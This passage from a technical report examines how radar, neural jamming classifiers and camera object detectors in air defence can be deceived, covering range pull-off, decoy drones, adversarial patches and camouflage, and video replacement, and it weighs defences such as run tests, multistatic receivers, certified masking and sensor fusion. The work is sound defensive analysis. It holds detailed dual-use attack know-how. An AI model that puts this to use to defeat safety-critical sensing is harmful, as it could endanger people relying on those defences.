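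The alarm threshold depends on how many false alarms a crew will tolerate. With 100 tracks, each tested every ten seconds, an alarm set at three standard errors would go off by chance about every 37 seconds, and crews would soon ignore it. At five standard errors it would go off by chance about once in two days and still catch this drift. Real errors follow the bell curve less closely, so the true rate would be higher. A slower drift needs a longer run of readings. At 20 m per scan, the residual settles at 29 m and the test needs about 40 readings to reach five standard errors, so it makes sense to test runs of several lengths at once.

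The test detects predictions that are repeatedly wrong in the same direction, but an aircraft can cause such errors without any deception, just by manoeuvring. If the drone turns and flies across the beam, its range stops falling. The tracker keeps predicting an approach at 50 m/s until it corrects its speed estimate, and the residuals begin exactly as they do in the table. An alarm triggered by every such run of errors would therefore go off whenever an aircraft turned.

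Doppler and bearing measurements can distinguish a real turn from this pull-off. The Doppler shift falls to almost nothing in a real turn, but in this pull-off it still indicates a closing speed of 50 m/s while the range stays constant, which is physically impossible. Ten seconds of flight across the beam would also carry the drone 500 m sideways, or 3.6 degrees as seen from vehicle A, which a camera accurate to a tenth of a degree would show clearly. A drone that brakes to a hover keeps its bearing, so only the Doppler comparison helps in that case.

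A more capable repeater also falsifies the Doppler shift to match the false change in range. Calatrava and colleagues describe this combination of range and velocity pull-off as a known threat to radars that measure speed. The combination also weakens the run test, because a tracker that keeps updating its speed estimate adopts the false speed. In a simple tracker that passes 0.4 of each residual into its speed estimate, the residuals shrink from 50 m to less than 1 m by the fifth scan. The average over ten scans is then about 12 m, or one standard error, which is too small to trigger an alarm. The false track now moves just as a hovering drone would. Detecting it requires evidence other than this radar's ranges and speeds, such as data from a sensor with a second viewpoint.

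### Changing the pulse

The survey sorts countermeasures into those that prevent deception, those that detect it and those that reduce its effects. Prevention mostly means making the pulse hard to copy. A repeater that works from stored pulses is always at least one pulse behind. If the radar changes a property such as the frequency, starting phase or pulse interval from one pulse to the next, an old copy no longer matches the current transmission, and the receiver can reject it.

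Changing a radar's frequency or pulse interval unpredictably protects against some deceptions much better than others. To make a drone look closer than it is, a repeater on board has to predict the radar's pulse and send its echo before the pulse arrives. Unpredictable pulses make that very difficult, and Calatrava and colleagues report that researchers regard such "pull-in" attacks as less practical for this reason. Range pull-off, which makes the drone look further away, remains effective against these radars because the repeater only needs to copy the current pulse and send it late. Varying the signal within each pulse partly protects against repeaters that capture a pulse in pieces and replay the pieces.

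Varying a radar's pulses unpredictably makes its output less clear. A radar detects faint objects by adding up the echoes of many similar pulses, and when the pulses differ, the sum has spurious peaks around the real one. Researchers have found ways to recover the lost clarity, but some need heavy computation and others rely on a fixed code, which an advanced repeater may learn to predict.

### Receivers in several places

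A multistatic radar has receivers at separate sites, and the distances measured for a real object all match one position. A repeater that only adds a delay lengthens every distance by the same amount, so the results generally do not match any single position.

How well this works depends on how far apart the receivers are. Suppose there is one receiver at vehicle A and one 10 km away on each side, east and west. A drone is 8 km north of A, and a repeater adds 600 m to each range. The two outer receivers together place the drone 8,929 m north of A, while the middle one places it at 8,600 m. This 329 m disagreement is obvious when each range is accurate to 20 m. If the outer receivers are only 2 km from A, the disagreement shrinks to 17 m, which is too small to distinguish from measurement error. Receivers on neighbouring vehicles would therefore add little protection against this deception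 if they compared ranges alone.

They can also compare the signals. An aircraft reflects radar differently in different directions, so genuine echoes vary from one receiver to the next, whereas copies from one repeater closely resemble each other. Both methods need receivers with well-synchronised clocks, because misaligned readings can look like deception or hide it.

Calatrava and colleagues also describe how several cooperating repeaters can determine a radar network's layout and send each radar its own false object, with the delays chosen so that all the ranges meet at one false position. Separate viewpoints are then not enough to expose the deception. One proposed remedy is to add receivers that never transmit and have the sites exchange data until they converge on a track. Silent receivers are presumably harder for an adversary to locate and allow for. The survey recommends more realistic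 assumptions in this research, since the sites in a real network do not all cover the same airspace.

### Trackers that expect deception

Some software tries to separate the false echo from the real one in the raw signal and remove it. Antennas can normally suppress interference from a given direction, but a repeater on the target is in the same direction as the target, so suppressing its signal would also suppress the real echo. One experimental design gives each antenna element a slightly different frequency. This makes the antenna's response depend on range as well as direction, so the software can also use range to separate the echoes.

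Other methods change the tracker rather than the signal. A crude one uses the nearer of two echoes on the same bearing, on the assumption that pull-off always adds distance. It fails if the nearer reading is a false alarm or if the deception makes the target appear closer.

Calatrava, Ranganathan and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigation of Radar Range Deception Jamming Using Random Finite Sets*, included false echoes in the tracker's model. An ordinary tracker assumes that unexplained readings are equally likely to fall anywhere. Their model also allows for some to fall behind the target, on the line from the radar through it. The tracker keeps up to 100 possible explanations of which reading is which, and drops those that put the false echo in front of the target. One version continuously estimates how far behind the target the false echo lies. A simpler version assumes a fixed distance with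 a wide margin.

They tested both in four simulated scenarios. The target flew either straight or through three sharp 3 g turns, with either one pull-off at a time or several overlapping. They ran each scenario 1,000 times. Each run lasted 100 steps of half a second and covered an area one kilometre square, with about 20 false alarms per scan. For comparison, they used a naive tracker that allowed for false alarms but not for deception, and a "clairvoyant" one that was given the source of every reading.

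The false echoes drew the naive tracker away from the target. Both new versions were nearly as accurate as the clairvoyant tracker and up to 20 m more accurate than the naive one. They lost almost no accuracy when there was no deception. Overlapping pull-offs could even help, because once a false echo's distance behind the target is known, the tracker can use that echo as another measurement of the target.

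The versions differed more in how well they detected deception. The adaptive version detected it reliably. In the fixed version, the estimated probability of deception fell towards zero once the false echo was more than 100 m from the target, although the attack continued. The fixed version's position estimate was not degraded, because the echo was by then too far away to capture the track, but a crew relying on the alarm would have received a false all-clear.

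Errors still jumped after each 3 g turn, and both versions needed about five steps, or two and a half seconds, to recover. The clairvoyant tracker also performed poorly in the turns, so the errors come partly from the difficulty of predicting a turning aircraft's path, not only from that of telling the echoes apart.

These results are encouraging, but the test conditions were fairly easy. The simulated radar could separate the real echo from the false one and detected each 98% of the time. The drifts were no faster than 5 m/s, a tenth of the speed in the running example. A powerful repeater that masked the real echo would leave the tracker with much less information. There seems to be no published follow-up that models the deception in the same way, so the 2024 tracker is best seen as a promising early step.

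### Neural networks that recognise jamming

Much recent work uses neural networks to classify the received signal. In this work, "jamming" covers both noise and deception. The network takes the signal itself, or a picture of how its frequencies change over time, and gives a probability for each type of interference. If it identifies the type correctly, the radar can choose a suitable response. Designers no longer have to set a detection threshold by hand, but Calatrava and colleagues point out that the networks need large amounts of training data and may overfit to the simulated environment that supplied it.

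In *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (October 2026), Xing, Dai and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology showed that high accuracy on simulated signals gives little protection against adversarial examples. They simulated 1,000 signals for each of ten kinds of jamming and tested nine networks from three families of design. On 1,000 unaltered signals, every network was more than 98% accurate, and six made no mistakes.

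The team then used one network at a time as a stand-in for a radar whose software the attacker cannot inspect. They computed small changes to the jamming signals that made the stand-in misclassify them, then tried the altered signals on the other eight networks. On average, 67% of the altered signals misled these other networks, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. The share depended heavily on how much the designs differed, ranging from 77% down to 43% between families. Running several unlike networks side by side would probably give a defender some protection, but not a great deal, because even the lowest rate was 43%.

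Nobody has yet tried this over the air. The team simulated delays, phase errors, noise and part of the receiver's processing, and left tests with real radio equipment to future work. They also acknowledge that the computation is far too slow for a live engagement, since it took about 0.8 seconds per signal and a repeater has to react within microseconds.

All ten classes were types of jamming, so a "success" means that the network named the wrong type, not that it mistook a false echo for a real aircraft. The wrong name could still lead a radar to choose the wrong countermeasure, but that is a smaller failure. In the one waveform that the team examined in detail, the background noise after filtering also rose by 5.8 decibels, or nearly fourfold. The team considers this tolerable for standard detectors, but a defender who monitored the noise level might notice it.

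Finally, the stand-ins and the targets came from the same set of nine networks and the same simulated signals, which a real attacker would not have. The study is therefore strong evidence that these networks are fragile, but only weak evidence that anyone can exploit this in the field. The fragility is a good reason to treat a network's output as one indication among several, alongside the run test and the comparison between receivers, which do not depend on the network.

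### Decoys

A decoy passes all of these checks because it is a real object at the position the radar reports. The residuals scatter around zero, widely spaced receivers measure the same position, and the reports that encryption protects are accurate. The only error is that the crew or the software misidentifies the object.

Calatrava and colleagues list three uses for decoys: overwhelming a defence with targets, drawing fire away from a more valuable object, and provoking a radar into revealing itself. Russia's air campaign against Ukraine relies heavily on the first. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* dates the first battlefield appearance of the Gerbera and Parody decoys to late July 2024. They imitate the shape or radar signature of the Shahed, the long-range attack drone they often accompany. British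 officials, quoted by The Washington Times (2024), described the decoys' purpose as "saturating or confusing the radar picture" and wearing out the crews. A decoy costs about $10,000, compared with $50,000 to $75,000 for a Shahed, according to Kyiv Post.

Roughly four in ten of the drones Russia launched in late 2025 were decoys. Ukrainian officials began publishing approximate numbers of armed drones on 8 September 2025. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, calculates from these numbers that armed drones made up 58% to 62% of launches in each of the last three months of the year, leaving 38% to 42% for decoys. Welsch, in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XII*, gives a decoy share of 38% for December, and a Ukrainian air force spokesman quoted in Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones* also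 put it at about 40%. These figures are probably all based on the same air force reports.

For the whole of 2025, Anokhin's table implies about 22,000 decoys among 54,538 launches, or 41%. The table applies the decoy share from later months to those before September, so the annual figure is less certain than it looks. The British estimate of the decoy share for November 2024 was as high as 60%.

Decoys also distort air defence statistics. In October 2026, according to *Success rate over 87%*, Ukraine's General Staff counted 2,597 drones in one week and 2,282 neutralised, with Shaheds and decoys counted together. Suppose 400 of 1,000 drones are decoys. If the defence stops every decoy and 470 of the 600 armed drones, its overall success rate is 87%, but its success rate against armed drones is 78%. Real figures also change when decoys are excluded. By Anokhin's count, hits in December 2025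 amounted to 17% of all drones launched and 29% of the armed ones.

It is less certain that decoys overwhelm the defence. They make up a larger share of the biggest attacks, yet those attacks tend to have the lowest hit rates, even when only armed drones are counted. On the night of 26–27 December 2025 Russia launched 519 drones, about 300 of them armed, and Anokhin counts 25 hits. Welsch, in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII*, likewise finds that interception rates held up during the large attacks of May 2026, when Ukraine stopped 91.5% of 7,503 drones over the month. Comparing large and small attacks isn't entirely fair, because large ones often go deep into well-defended territory while small ones hit towns near the front. Anokhin also argues that the large attacks mainly aim to use up interceptors so that more missiles get through, and drone hit rates do not measure that.

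### Telling decoys from armed drones

The Ukrainian counts show that decoys can be told apart from armed drones, at least approximately. It is unclear whether crews did this while the drones were in flight or investigators did it from wreckage, and the counts have no error rates. Size, engine heat, flight behaviour and radio emissions could all help in principle, but there is little time to examine them. Welsch reports that waves of up to 50 drones within 30 seconds are not uncommon over the Black Sea, which leaves as little as 0.6 seconds per drone.

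Even an imperfect classifier could help a crew decide which drones to engage first, but ignoring every drone it labels a decoy would be dangerous. Suppose that 100 drones approach, 60 of them armed, and that the software labels nine in ten of each kind correctly. It calls 42 drones decoys, of which six are armed. If the crew ignores all 42, those six fly on unopposed, even when there are interceptors to spare. Suppose instead that the crew has only 60 interceptors and that each one hits. If the crew picks targets at random, it stops 36 armed drones on average and misses 24. If it first engages the drones labelled as armed, only about six armed drones get through.

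Decoys were never quite harmless, although the numbers are based on that assumption. British officials said in 2024 that some carried up to 5 kg of explosive, and Anokhin adds that decoys also carry out video reconnaissance. The distinction between decoys and attack drones weakened further in November 2026. Kyiv Independent's *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* reports an analysis by Ukrainian military intelligence of an enlarged Gerbera with a 25 kg warhead and a range of 1,200 km. Software trained to classify the Gerbera's shape as harmless would now give dangerous advice, even though no one had tampered with its code or training data.

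## Manipulated camera and infrared images

Radar can show where a drone is, but crews usually need a camera to tell whether it is armed, a decoy or a friendly aircraft. In newer systems, an image model (software trained on labelled pictures) classifies the object first. An adversary who misleads that model can cause a correctly located track to be mislabelled, or stop the camera from reporting the object at all.

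### From pixels to a label

The model receives an image as a grid of numbers for the brightness of each pixel. It multiplies these numbers by weights learned in training, adds the products, and repeats the process through many layers to produce a score for each possible label. A fixed formula converts the score into a confidence between 0 and 100%, but this confidence is not a measured probability. A model with labels only for aircraft and birds may give a balloon one of those labels with high confidence.

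An object detector does this for many parts of the image at once. It draws a box around each likely object and discards boxes below a set confidence, often 50%. Images that score exactly at that threshold form the decision boundary, and an image close to it needs only a slight change to produce a different result.

An invented single-layer model illustrates why slight changes to an image are enough to cause a wrong result. Its input is a 10,000-pixel image of a drone, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Each pixel has a weight of +0.02 or −0.02, and the total score is 2, which corresponds to 88% confidence that the image shows a drone. An attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens every other pixel by 0.02. The score falls by 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 4, to −2, and the confidence drops to 12%. A person would hardly notice the difference. Random changes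 of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.04.

A large change to a small area can move the score just as much. If the attacker controls 400 pixels, 4% of the total, and turns them from mid-grey to black or white, the score moves by 400 × 0.5 × 0.02, which is again 4. Real models have many layers, but they respond to small changes in roughly the same way as this one. Anyone who has the model can compute whether to brighten or darken each pixel.

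The result is an adversarial example. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, give the attacker's objective for printed patterns, and a simplified version covers both cases:

minimise, over δ in S: E[ c( A(x, δ, t) ) ]

- x is the original image.
- δ is the change the attacker makes.
- S is the set of changes open to the attacker, such as a tiny change to every pixel or any change within one small area.
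- t stands for the viewing conditions, including distance, angle and light.
- A places the change in the image under those conditions.
- c is the model's confidence that the real object is there.
- E is the average over many images and conditions.

The attacker needs c, and so needs either the target model or a similar one to practise on. The average matters most outdoors, because a pattern that works in a single photograph may fail when the camera moves.

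*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, reports a test of the faint, whole-image version of the attack. The test used recordings of nine military and civilian vehicles at 1 to 4.5 km. The detector was YOLOv3, a 2018 model retrained on the same recordings. In daytime infrared images, a pattern computed from two of the vehicles cut the detector's mean average precision, a measure of how well it found the vehicles, from 0.62 to 0.02 on the other seven. In visible light the score fell from 0.70 to 0.19. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

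The patterns worked much less well on other cameras. The daytime infrared pattern lowered scores by 39% in night-time infrared and by 29% in visible light, and the visible-light pattern lowered infrared scores by 7% at most. The test also assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the model. The team added the pattern to the recorded frames instead of painting it on a vehicle, and a real attacker would need access to the video stream to do the same. Van Lier and colleagues call this a worst case and consider it unlikely to succeed against a well-protected military system.

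### Camouflage, patterns, glare and false video

Reports of "fooling the camera" can refer to four different things, which need different defences.

| Method | What the attacker needs | Effect of distance and angle | Effect of weather and movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camouflage | Paint, netting or foliage on the attacker's own equipment | Usually works better from far away, where less detail is visible | Snow or a new background can expose it, and so can movement |
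| Printed adversarial pattern | An object to put it on, and the target model or a similar one | Fades when the detail becomes too small or the view too oblique | Light, rain and dirt change its colours; movement blurs it |
| Interference with the camera | A bright light in the camera's view, or access to the lens | Glare depends on the direction of the light; a dirty lens affects objects at every distance | Fog spreads glare; turning the camera may remove glare but not dirt |
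| Replacement of the video | Access to the camera's cable, computer or network | None | None directly, but the false video must match the camera's own movement |

Ordinary camouflage hides an object from people as well as software, and its designer does not need to know about any model. The striped paint that appeared on Russian military vehicles in 2026 is a borderline case. In RNL's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys of a University of Texas navigation laboratory explains that the paint makes a vehicle conspicuous to a person but unlike the pictures used to train a classifier. Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to stop working once developers retrain the model on thousands of images of striped vehicles. The Russians can then change the paint. RNL gives no figures for how often the stripes work.

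Some researchers are trying to make computed patterns look more like conventional camouflage. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) restricts its patterns to a fixed set of colours, but explicitly makes no claim of physical stealth.

Interfering with the camera requires no knowledge of the model either. A strong light drives some pixels to their maximum value, so they carry no information, and scattered light reduces contrast in the rest of the image. Dirt on the lens appears as a soft blur because it is too close to be in focus. Like jamming, these effects become a loss of integrity only if the system fails to report them, for example by reporting an empty sky instead. Someone with access to the camera could also create an adversarial example by placing on the lens a transparent pattern computed against the model.

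Replacing the video gives an attacker the most control. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes a research attack that intercepts camera data before the computer's operating system processes it. Distance and weather don't weaken such an attack, but the attacker must break into the system, so the main defence is to secure the video stream.

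### Physical tests from 2025 and 2026

Patterns that perform well on a model car can lose much of their effect on a real one. *R-PGA* (2026) tested camouflage on a 1:24 scale car, using about 1,200 photographs of each pattern, taken from all sides under three levels of light. The YOLOv3 detector's average precision fell from 91% on the plain car to 28% on the camouflaged one. The pattern worked best in normal light, where average precision was 18%, and worst in low light, where it was 36%. An older pattern lowered the overall figure only to 83%, so one design's results are a poor guide to another's. The camera was 20 to 50 cm from the car, equivalent to roughly 5 to 12 m for a full-size car.

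Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, covered a full-size car in an adversarial pattern and photographed it outdoors. They turned it to face each of the four compass directions, walked round it at two distances, and took more pictures from a roof about two storeys up. The camouflage measurably affected several detectors, but the effect was "significantly attenuated" compared with the digital tests. They attribute this to losses in transferring the pattern, to the surroundings and to the detectors' own robustness. They had computed the pattern for a different model of car, so a pattern made for the test car might have worked better. The result is still more relevant to real vehicles than any from a 1:24 model.

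*CDUPatch* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a single printed pattern designed to mislead both visible and infrared detectors that use drone-mounted cameras. This is possible because colours absorb different amounts of sunlight and warm up differently. Three patterns worked on parked cars from 10 or 20 m up to 90 or 100 m. They worked from every side, but only while the angle between pattern and camera stayed below about 50 to 60 degrees. *CDUPatch* also gives success rates of 71.5% in visible light and 75.6% in infrared under a caption that describes them as real-world results, but the same two figures appear among its results for digitally altered images, so it is unclear whether they were measured outdoors. A pattern that relies on the sun's heat would presumably fade in infrared after dark, when infrared cameras are most needed.

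Heat causes other difficulties for the attacker. *AdvDyn* (2026) notes that fixed infrared patterns lose their sharp edges outdoors and that their temperature drifts. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) avoids fine detail by using smooth, cold shapes, and reports a 92.59% success rate in physical tests against pedestrian detectors. This result may not apply to vehicles, because a vehicle with a hot engine looks very different in infrared from a walking person.

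Tests on altered photographs can also rank patterns in the wrong order. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared patterns on a car's roof with patterns on the ground around it. In digital images, the ground patterns cut the detector's confidence by 86% and the roof patterns by 73%. In pictures taken outdoors from about 40 m up, the ground patterns cut it by only 25% to 57% and the roof patterns by 66% to 80%. The table of outdoor results cites a 2022 study, so these measurements are probably not new.

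In the digital test, a random pattern on the car's roof lowered average precision from 56% to 20%, and the computed pattern lowered it to 6%. Part of the effect therefore came from covering much of the roof, which evidently confuses this detector whatever the cover looks like. Without the random pattern for comparison, testers would have attributed the whole drop to the attack's design.

Distance probably protects air-defence cameras better than any other protection discussed here. In an indicative test by Zheng and colleagues, with 30 printed patterns and 540 phone pictures of people, average precision recovered from 60% to 85% as distance increased to 9 m. For a hypothetical camera that spreads a 10-degree view over 2,000 pixels, a 2 m drone at 8 km is about three pixels wide, too small to show a pattern. At 500 m the drone is 46 pixels wide, but at 50 m/s it is only ten seconds away. Vehicle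 cameras that identify objects on the ground at short range are more exposed.

### Training on attacked images

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which engineers add manipulated images with the correct labels to the training data. In a stronger form, they repeatedly compute new patterns against the current model and retrain it.

Adyolo, a detector that also learns to recognise patterns, is trained this way. It is one of 11 defences in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, which has 13 kinds of attack and 94,000 images. Most of the comparisons measure how well a detector finds people partly covered by a pattern. Average precision was 31% with no defence and 63% with Adyolo.

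Adyolo still struggled with unfamiliar patterns, meaning those missing from its training data. Retraining it on the team's larger collection raised its score from 8% to 38% against one unfamiliar clothing pattern, but only from 18% to 22% against a second unfamiliar pattern. More varied training data helps, but nobody can collect every pattern in advance.

An attacker who knows about the training can run the same minimisation against the new model. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) warn in *CertMask* that defences without a formal guarantee often fail against attackers who adapt to them. Keeping the model secret helps only partly. In digital tests by Long and colleagues, patterns hid 57% to 70% of the vehicles from the detector they were computed for, and 45% to 57% from other detectors.

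### Finding and removing suspicious regions

Another group of defences looks for the pattern, blanks it out, and passes the cleaned image to the detector. The three best in the benchmark, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, each raised average precision to about 76%. Their worst results were 56%, 41% and 47%, respectively.

NAPGuard located patterns most accurately, but NutNet restored more of the detector's performance. A buyer should therefore ask how many real objects the system finds under attack rather than how many patterns it locates. Patterns that look like natural pictures are harder to locate but weaker. With no defence, detectors kept an average precision of 71% to 73% against two such patterns, compared with 34% to 44% against three conspicuous ones.

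PAD is also slow, taking about 30 seconds per image, during which the drone in the running example flies 1,500 m. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri) proposes scoring defences on whether they work in real time, how they cope with new threats, how well people can understand them and how much computing they need. PAD would score badly on real-time use however accurate it was.

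Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the pattern to defeat both it and the detector. Some defences failed easily. For example, one that looks for abrupt changes in texture is vulnerable to a pattern computed to be smooth. Defences that involve randomness, or that target a property the pattern depends on, held up better. PAD was largely unaffected because its large, complex model makes the attacker's calculation difficult, but a better method of calculation might succeed.

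PAD had a different weakness in the phone pictures, where it sometimes mistook people for patterns and removed them. In air defence, a filter that erases a real drone helps the attacker, so the system should show the crew which areas it has blanked out and keep the original image.

### What a certificate guarantees

Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no pattern within stated limits can change the model's output. The proof usually covers a single rectangular patch of known maximum size, with any content and anywhere in the image.

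One established method, PatchCleanser, covers part of the image with a blank mask, has the model label the image, and repeats this with the mask in different places. At least one mask hides the attacker's patch completely, so the attacker cannot influence the resulting label. To identify that label, the software adds a second mask and again tries every position. A label obtained with the patch hidden stays the same wherever the second mask is placed, while a false label changes to the true one when the second mask hides the patch. This is proven only for images that the model labels correctly with any two masks in place.

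Lyu and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs. Its ordinary accuracy was 84%, and its certified accuracy was 62% for patches covering 2% of the image. Their own method, CertMask, uses one round of masks and raises certified accuracy to 76%. However, when the answers conflict, CertMask picks the label that appears a set number of times among them, and it isn't obvious what prevents an attacker from producing a second label with the same count.

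Knowing the defence does not help an attacker who stays within its limits, so the obvious response is to exceed them with a larger patch, a second patch, camouflage over the whole vehicle, or glare. The limits are also poorly suited to small targets. In an image of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, a square patch covering 2% of the image is 283 pixels wide, and any mask that covers it would also hide the 46-pixel drone. The software would first have to crop the image closely around the drone.

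These figures come from photographs known to be clean, but an operator has to judge images that may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a patch has changed the unprotected model's answer, earlier masking methods can never certify the correct label, even if they recover it. The new method uses up to four masks at once and certifies the correct label for 35.1% of patched cases on ImageNet, with patches 16 pixels wide. A working system could show that certificate to the crew, although most patched images would still not receive one.

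Guaranteeing that a patched image triggers an alarm is easier than guaranteeing that it is labelled correctly. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes methods guaranteed to flag every harmful patched version of a certified image. For object detectors, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard, which raises an alert when it finds signs of an object that the ordinary detector has not reported. DetectorGuard covers only patches that hide objects, and it lowers performance on clean images by less than 1%.

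Certified defences for detectors still trade accuracy for guarantees. With one patch per image, the two in the benchmark reached an average precision of about 69% on YOLOv3, compared with 87% for NutNet. The comparison favours NutNet because it used a known attack that had not been adapted to either kind of defence.

### Comparing frames

A printed pattern has to keep working across many frames as the distance and angle change. Suppose it hides a vehicle in 60% of frames, frames are independent, and the tracker opens a track after three detections in five frames. Any group of five frames then has a 32% chance of opening a track. At 25 frames a second, the chance that the tracker opens one within two seconds is about 98%.

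Real frames are not independent, because a pattern that works from one angle will probably still work a moment later. The calculation is therefore optimistic, especially when neither the camera nor the object is moving much. Software can also look for suspicious changes, such as a confidence score that drops sharply while the object's outline stays the same. Woo and Lee recommend this kind of check for aerial video but did not test it.

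Comparing frames makes brief failures less harmful, but an informed attacker can exploit the tracker's memory. Li and colleagues describe "tracker hijacking", in which an attack designed for the tracker changes only a few frames but causes a lasting tracking failure. The principle resembles range pull-off in radar.

### Camera health checks

A health check tests whether the camera still produces usable images, independently of the image model's output. Software can count the pixels at their maximum value and check whether edges have softened and whether a distant landmark still appears in the right place. Turning the camera slightly helps to locate a fault, since a mark that stays in the same part of the image is on the lens or the sensor, not in the sky. Fog and rain can trigger the same warnings, which is acceptable if the display shows "camera degraded" without attributing the problem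 to an attack.

The printed patterns pass these checks because the camera is working correctly and shows what is in front of it, but patterns added to the video may fail them. Van Lier and colleagues point out that their faint pattern contains finer detail than the camera's optics would normally produce. This detail can make compressed files larger and shows up when software analyses the image by spatial frequency. An attacker who knew of the check could compute a smoother pattern, which would probably be less effective, but Van Lier and colleagues did not test this.

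Replayed video of a clear sky would pass a test of sharpness and brightness. A better check is to turn the camera by a small, unpredictable angle and see whether the image moves by the right amount. An attacker who knows about this check has to generate a convincing new view immediately, which is much harder than replaying a recording. An attacker who can also read the command sent to the camera's motor could shift a wide-angle recording to match, so the check depends on keeping that command secret.

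## What combining sensors protects and what it does not

A second sensor protects against a given deception only if it is independent, meaning that it measures the quantity the adversary has falsified and the same act cannot fool it as well. A sensor that fails either condition may still help in normal use. Designers often argue that a system with both a radar and a camera is much harder to fool than a system with one, because deceiving each takes different equipment, but this holds only when the sensors are independent.

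A second sensor adds less protection when a single act can fool both. Suppose, for illustration, that an adversary fools each of two sensors in one attempt in ten. If the successes are independent, both sensors fail together in one attempt in 100, so the second sensor removes nine tenths of the risk. If half of the successes come from a single act that fools both, they fail together in at least five attempts in 100, and the second sensor removes only about half of the risk.

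### A false range seen from two vehicles

If a repeater on the drone in the running example makes the drone appear on radar 8.5 km north of vehicle A instead of 8 km, the false echo still comes from the drone's true direction. A's camera also shows the drone due north, and an operator could easily take this agreement as confirmation of the range, even though the camera measures only direction.

Vehicle B, 2 km to the east, has a view from the side, so a change in the drone's range also changes the direction in which B's camera should find it:

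- true position, 8 km north of A: arctan(2 / 8) = 14.0 degrees west of north
- false position, 8.5 km north of A: arctan(2 / 8.5) = 13.2 degrees west of north

B's camera measures 14.0 degrees, 0.8 degrees from the direction the radar track implies. If each camera is accurate to a tenth of a degree and the radar to 20 m, the combined uncertainty of the comparison is about 0.14 degrees. The gap is then more than five standard deviations, which would almost never happen by chance.

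Smaller shifts are harder to catch. The range has to be wrong by about 260 m before the gap reaches three standard deviations. The vehicles' positions matter too. If B were only 500 m east of A, the 500 m shift would produce a gap of 0.2 degrees, and ordinary errors produce a gap that large in about one comparison in seven. If B were directly behind A, on the line to the drone, there would be no gap.

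The check also requires an accurate position for B. If B's navigation system placed the vehicle 125 m too far east, the two cameras' lines of sight would cross 8.5 km north of A, and B would appear to confirm the false range. An adversary who can disturb B's satellite navigation as well as A's radar may therefore defeat the check.

Other falsehoods need other second sensors, as these examples show.

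| Falsehood | Sensor that wrongly seems to confirm the picture | Sensor that could expose the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| False range on the true bearing | Camera on the same vehicle | Camera on a vehicle well to one side |
| Decoy that looks to radar like an attack drone | A second radar of the same type | Camera or infrared camera, if the decoy is close enough to show detail |
| Printed pattern that hides a vehicle from an image model | A second camera with the same model | Radar, which does not respond to the printed colours |
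| Wrong position for vehicle A itself | Every sensor on A that reports relative to the vehicle | A landmark at a known position |

Some pairs of sensors are only partly independent. Two cameras with different image models are an example, because many patterns computed to mislead one model also mislead others.

### Why fewer than half may be false

When two sensors disagree about a range, software cannot tell from the two numbers which one is wrong. A third sensor can show which. Suppose three sensors report the drone's range as 7,990, 8,010 and 8,500 m. The average is 8,167 m, which is wrong by more than 150 m because of one false reading. The median, or middle value, is 8,010 m, and would stay the same if the adversary raised the false reading to 50 km.

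The median fails when two of the three readings are false. If the accurate reading is 8,010 m and the false ones are 8,500 and 8,520 m, the median is 8,500 m. *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Adversarial Attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2014) showed that a better formula would not help. The paper is about secure state estimation, which means working out the true state of a system, such as a drone's position and speed, when an adversary controls some of the sensors and can make them report anything. The defender doesn't know which sensors these are.

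If an adversary controls up to k sensors, the defender can be sure of recovering the true state only if any two different states produce different readings on more than 2k sensors during the period of observation. Suppose that "drone at 8,000 m" and "drone at 8,500 m" differ on only two sensors, and that the adversary controls one of them. One sensor reports 8,000 m and the other 8,500 m. The defender would receive the same data if the drone were at 8,000 m and the second sensor were false, or if it were at 8,500 m and the first were false, so no computation could determine which is the case.

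If each sensor alone could determine the state, any two states would differ on every sensor. The condition then becomes simply

number of sensors > 2 × number of false sensors

so fewer than half may be false. Three sensors can tolerate one false one, four can still tolerate only one, and five can tolerate two.

Most real sensors cannot determine the state alone. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) gives the general rule that, with exact readings, a system can withstand k false sensors only if it can still determine the state after losing any 2k sensors. The running example fails this test even for one false sensor, because losing A's radar and B's camera leaves only A's camera, which cannot measure range. The 0.8-degree gap is equally consistent with a false radar range and with B's camera pointing 0.8 degrees off.

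Detecting a false reading takes fewer sensors than correcting it. Any two of the three sensors can locate the drone, so an adversary who controls only one cannot make all three agree on a false position unless the shift is small enough to pass as measurement error. A third vehicle with a camera, 2 km west of A, would also allow correction. The three cameras' lines of sight would all cross at 8 km, so if only one sensor were wrong, it would have to be the radar.

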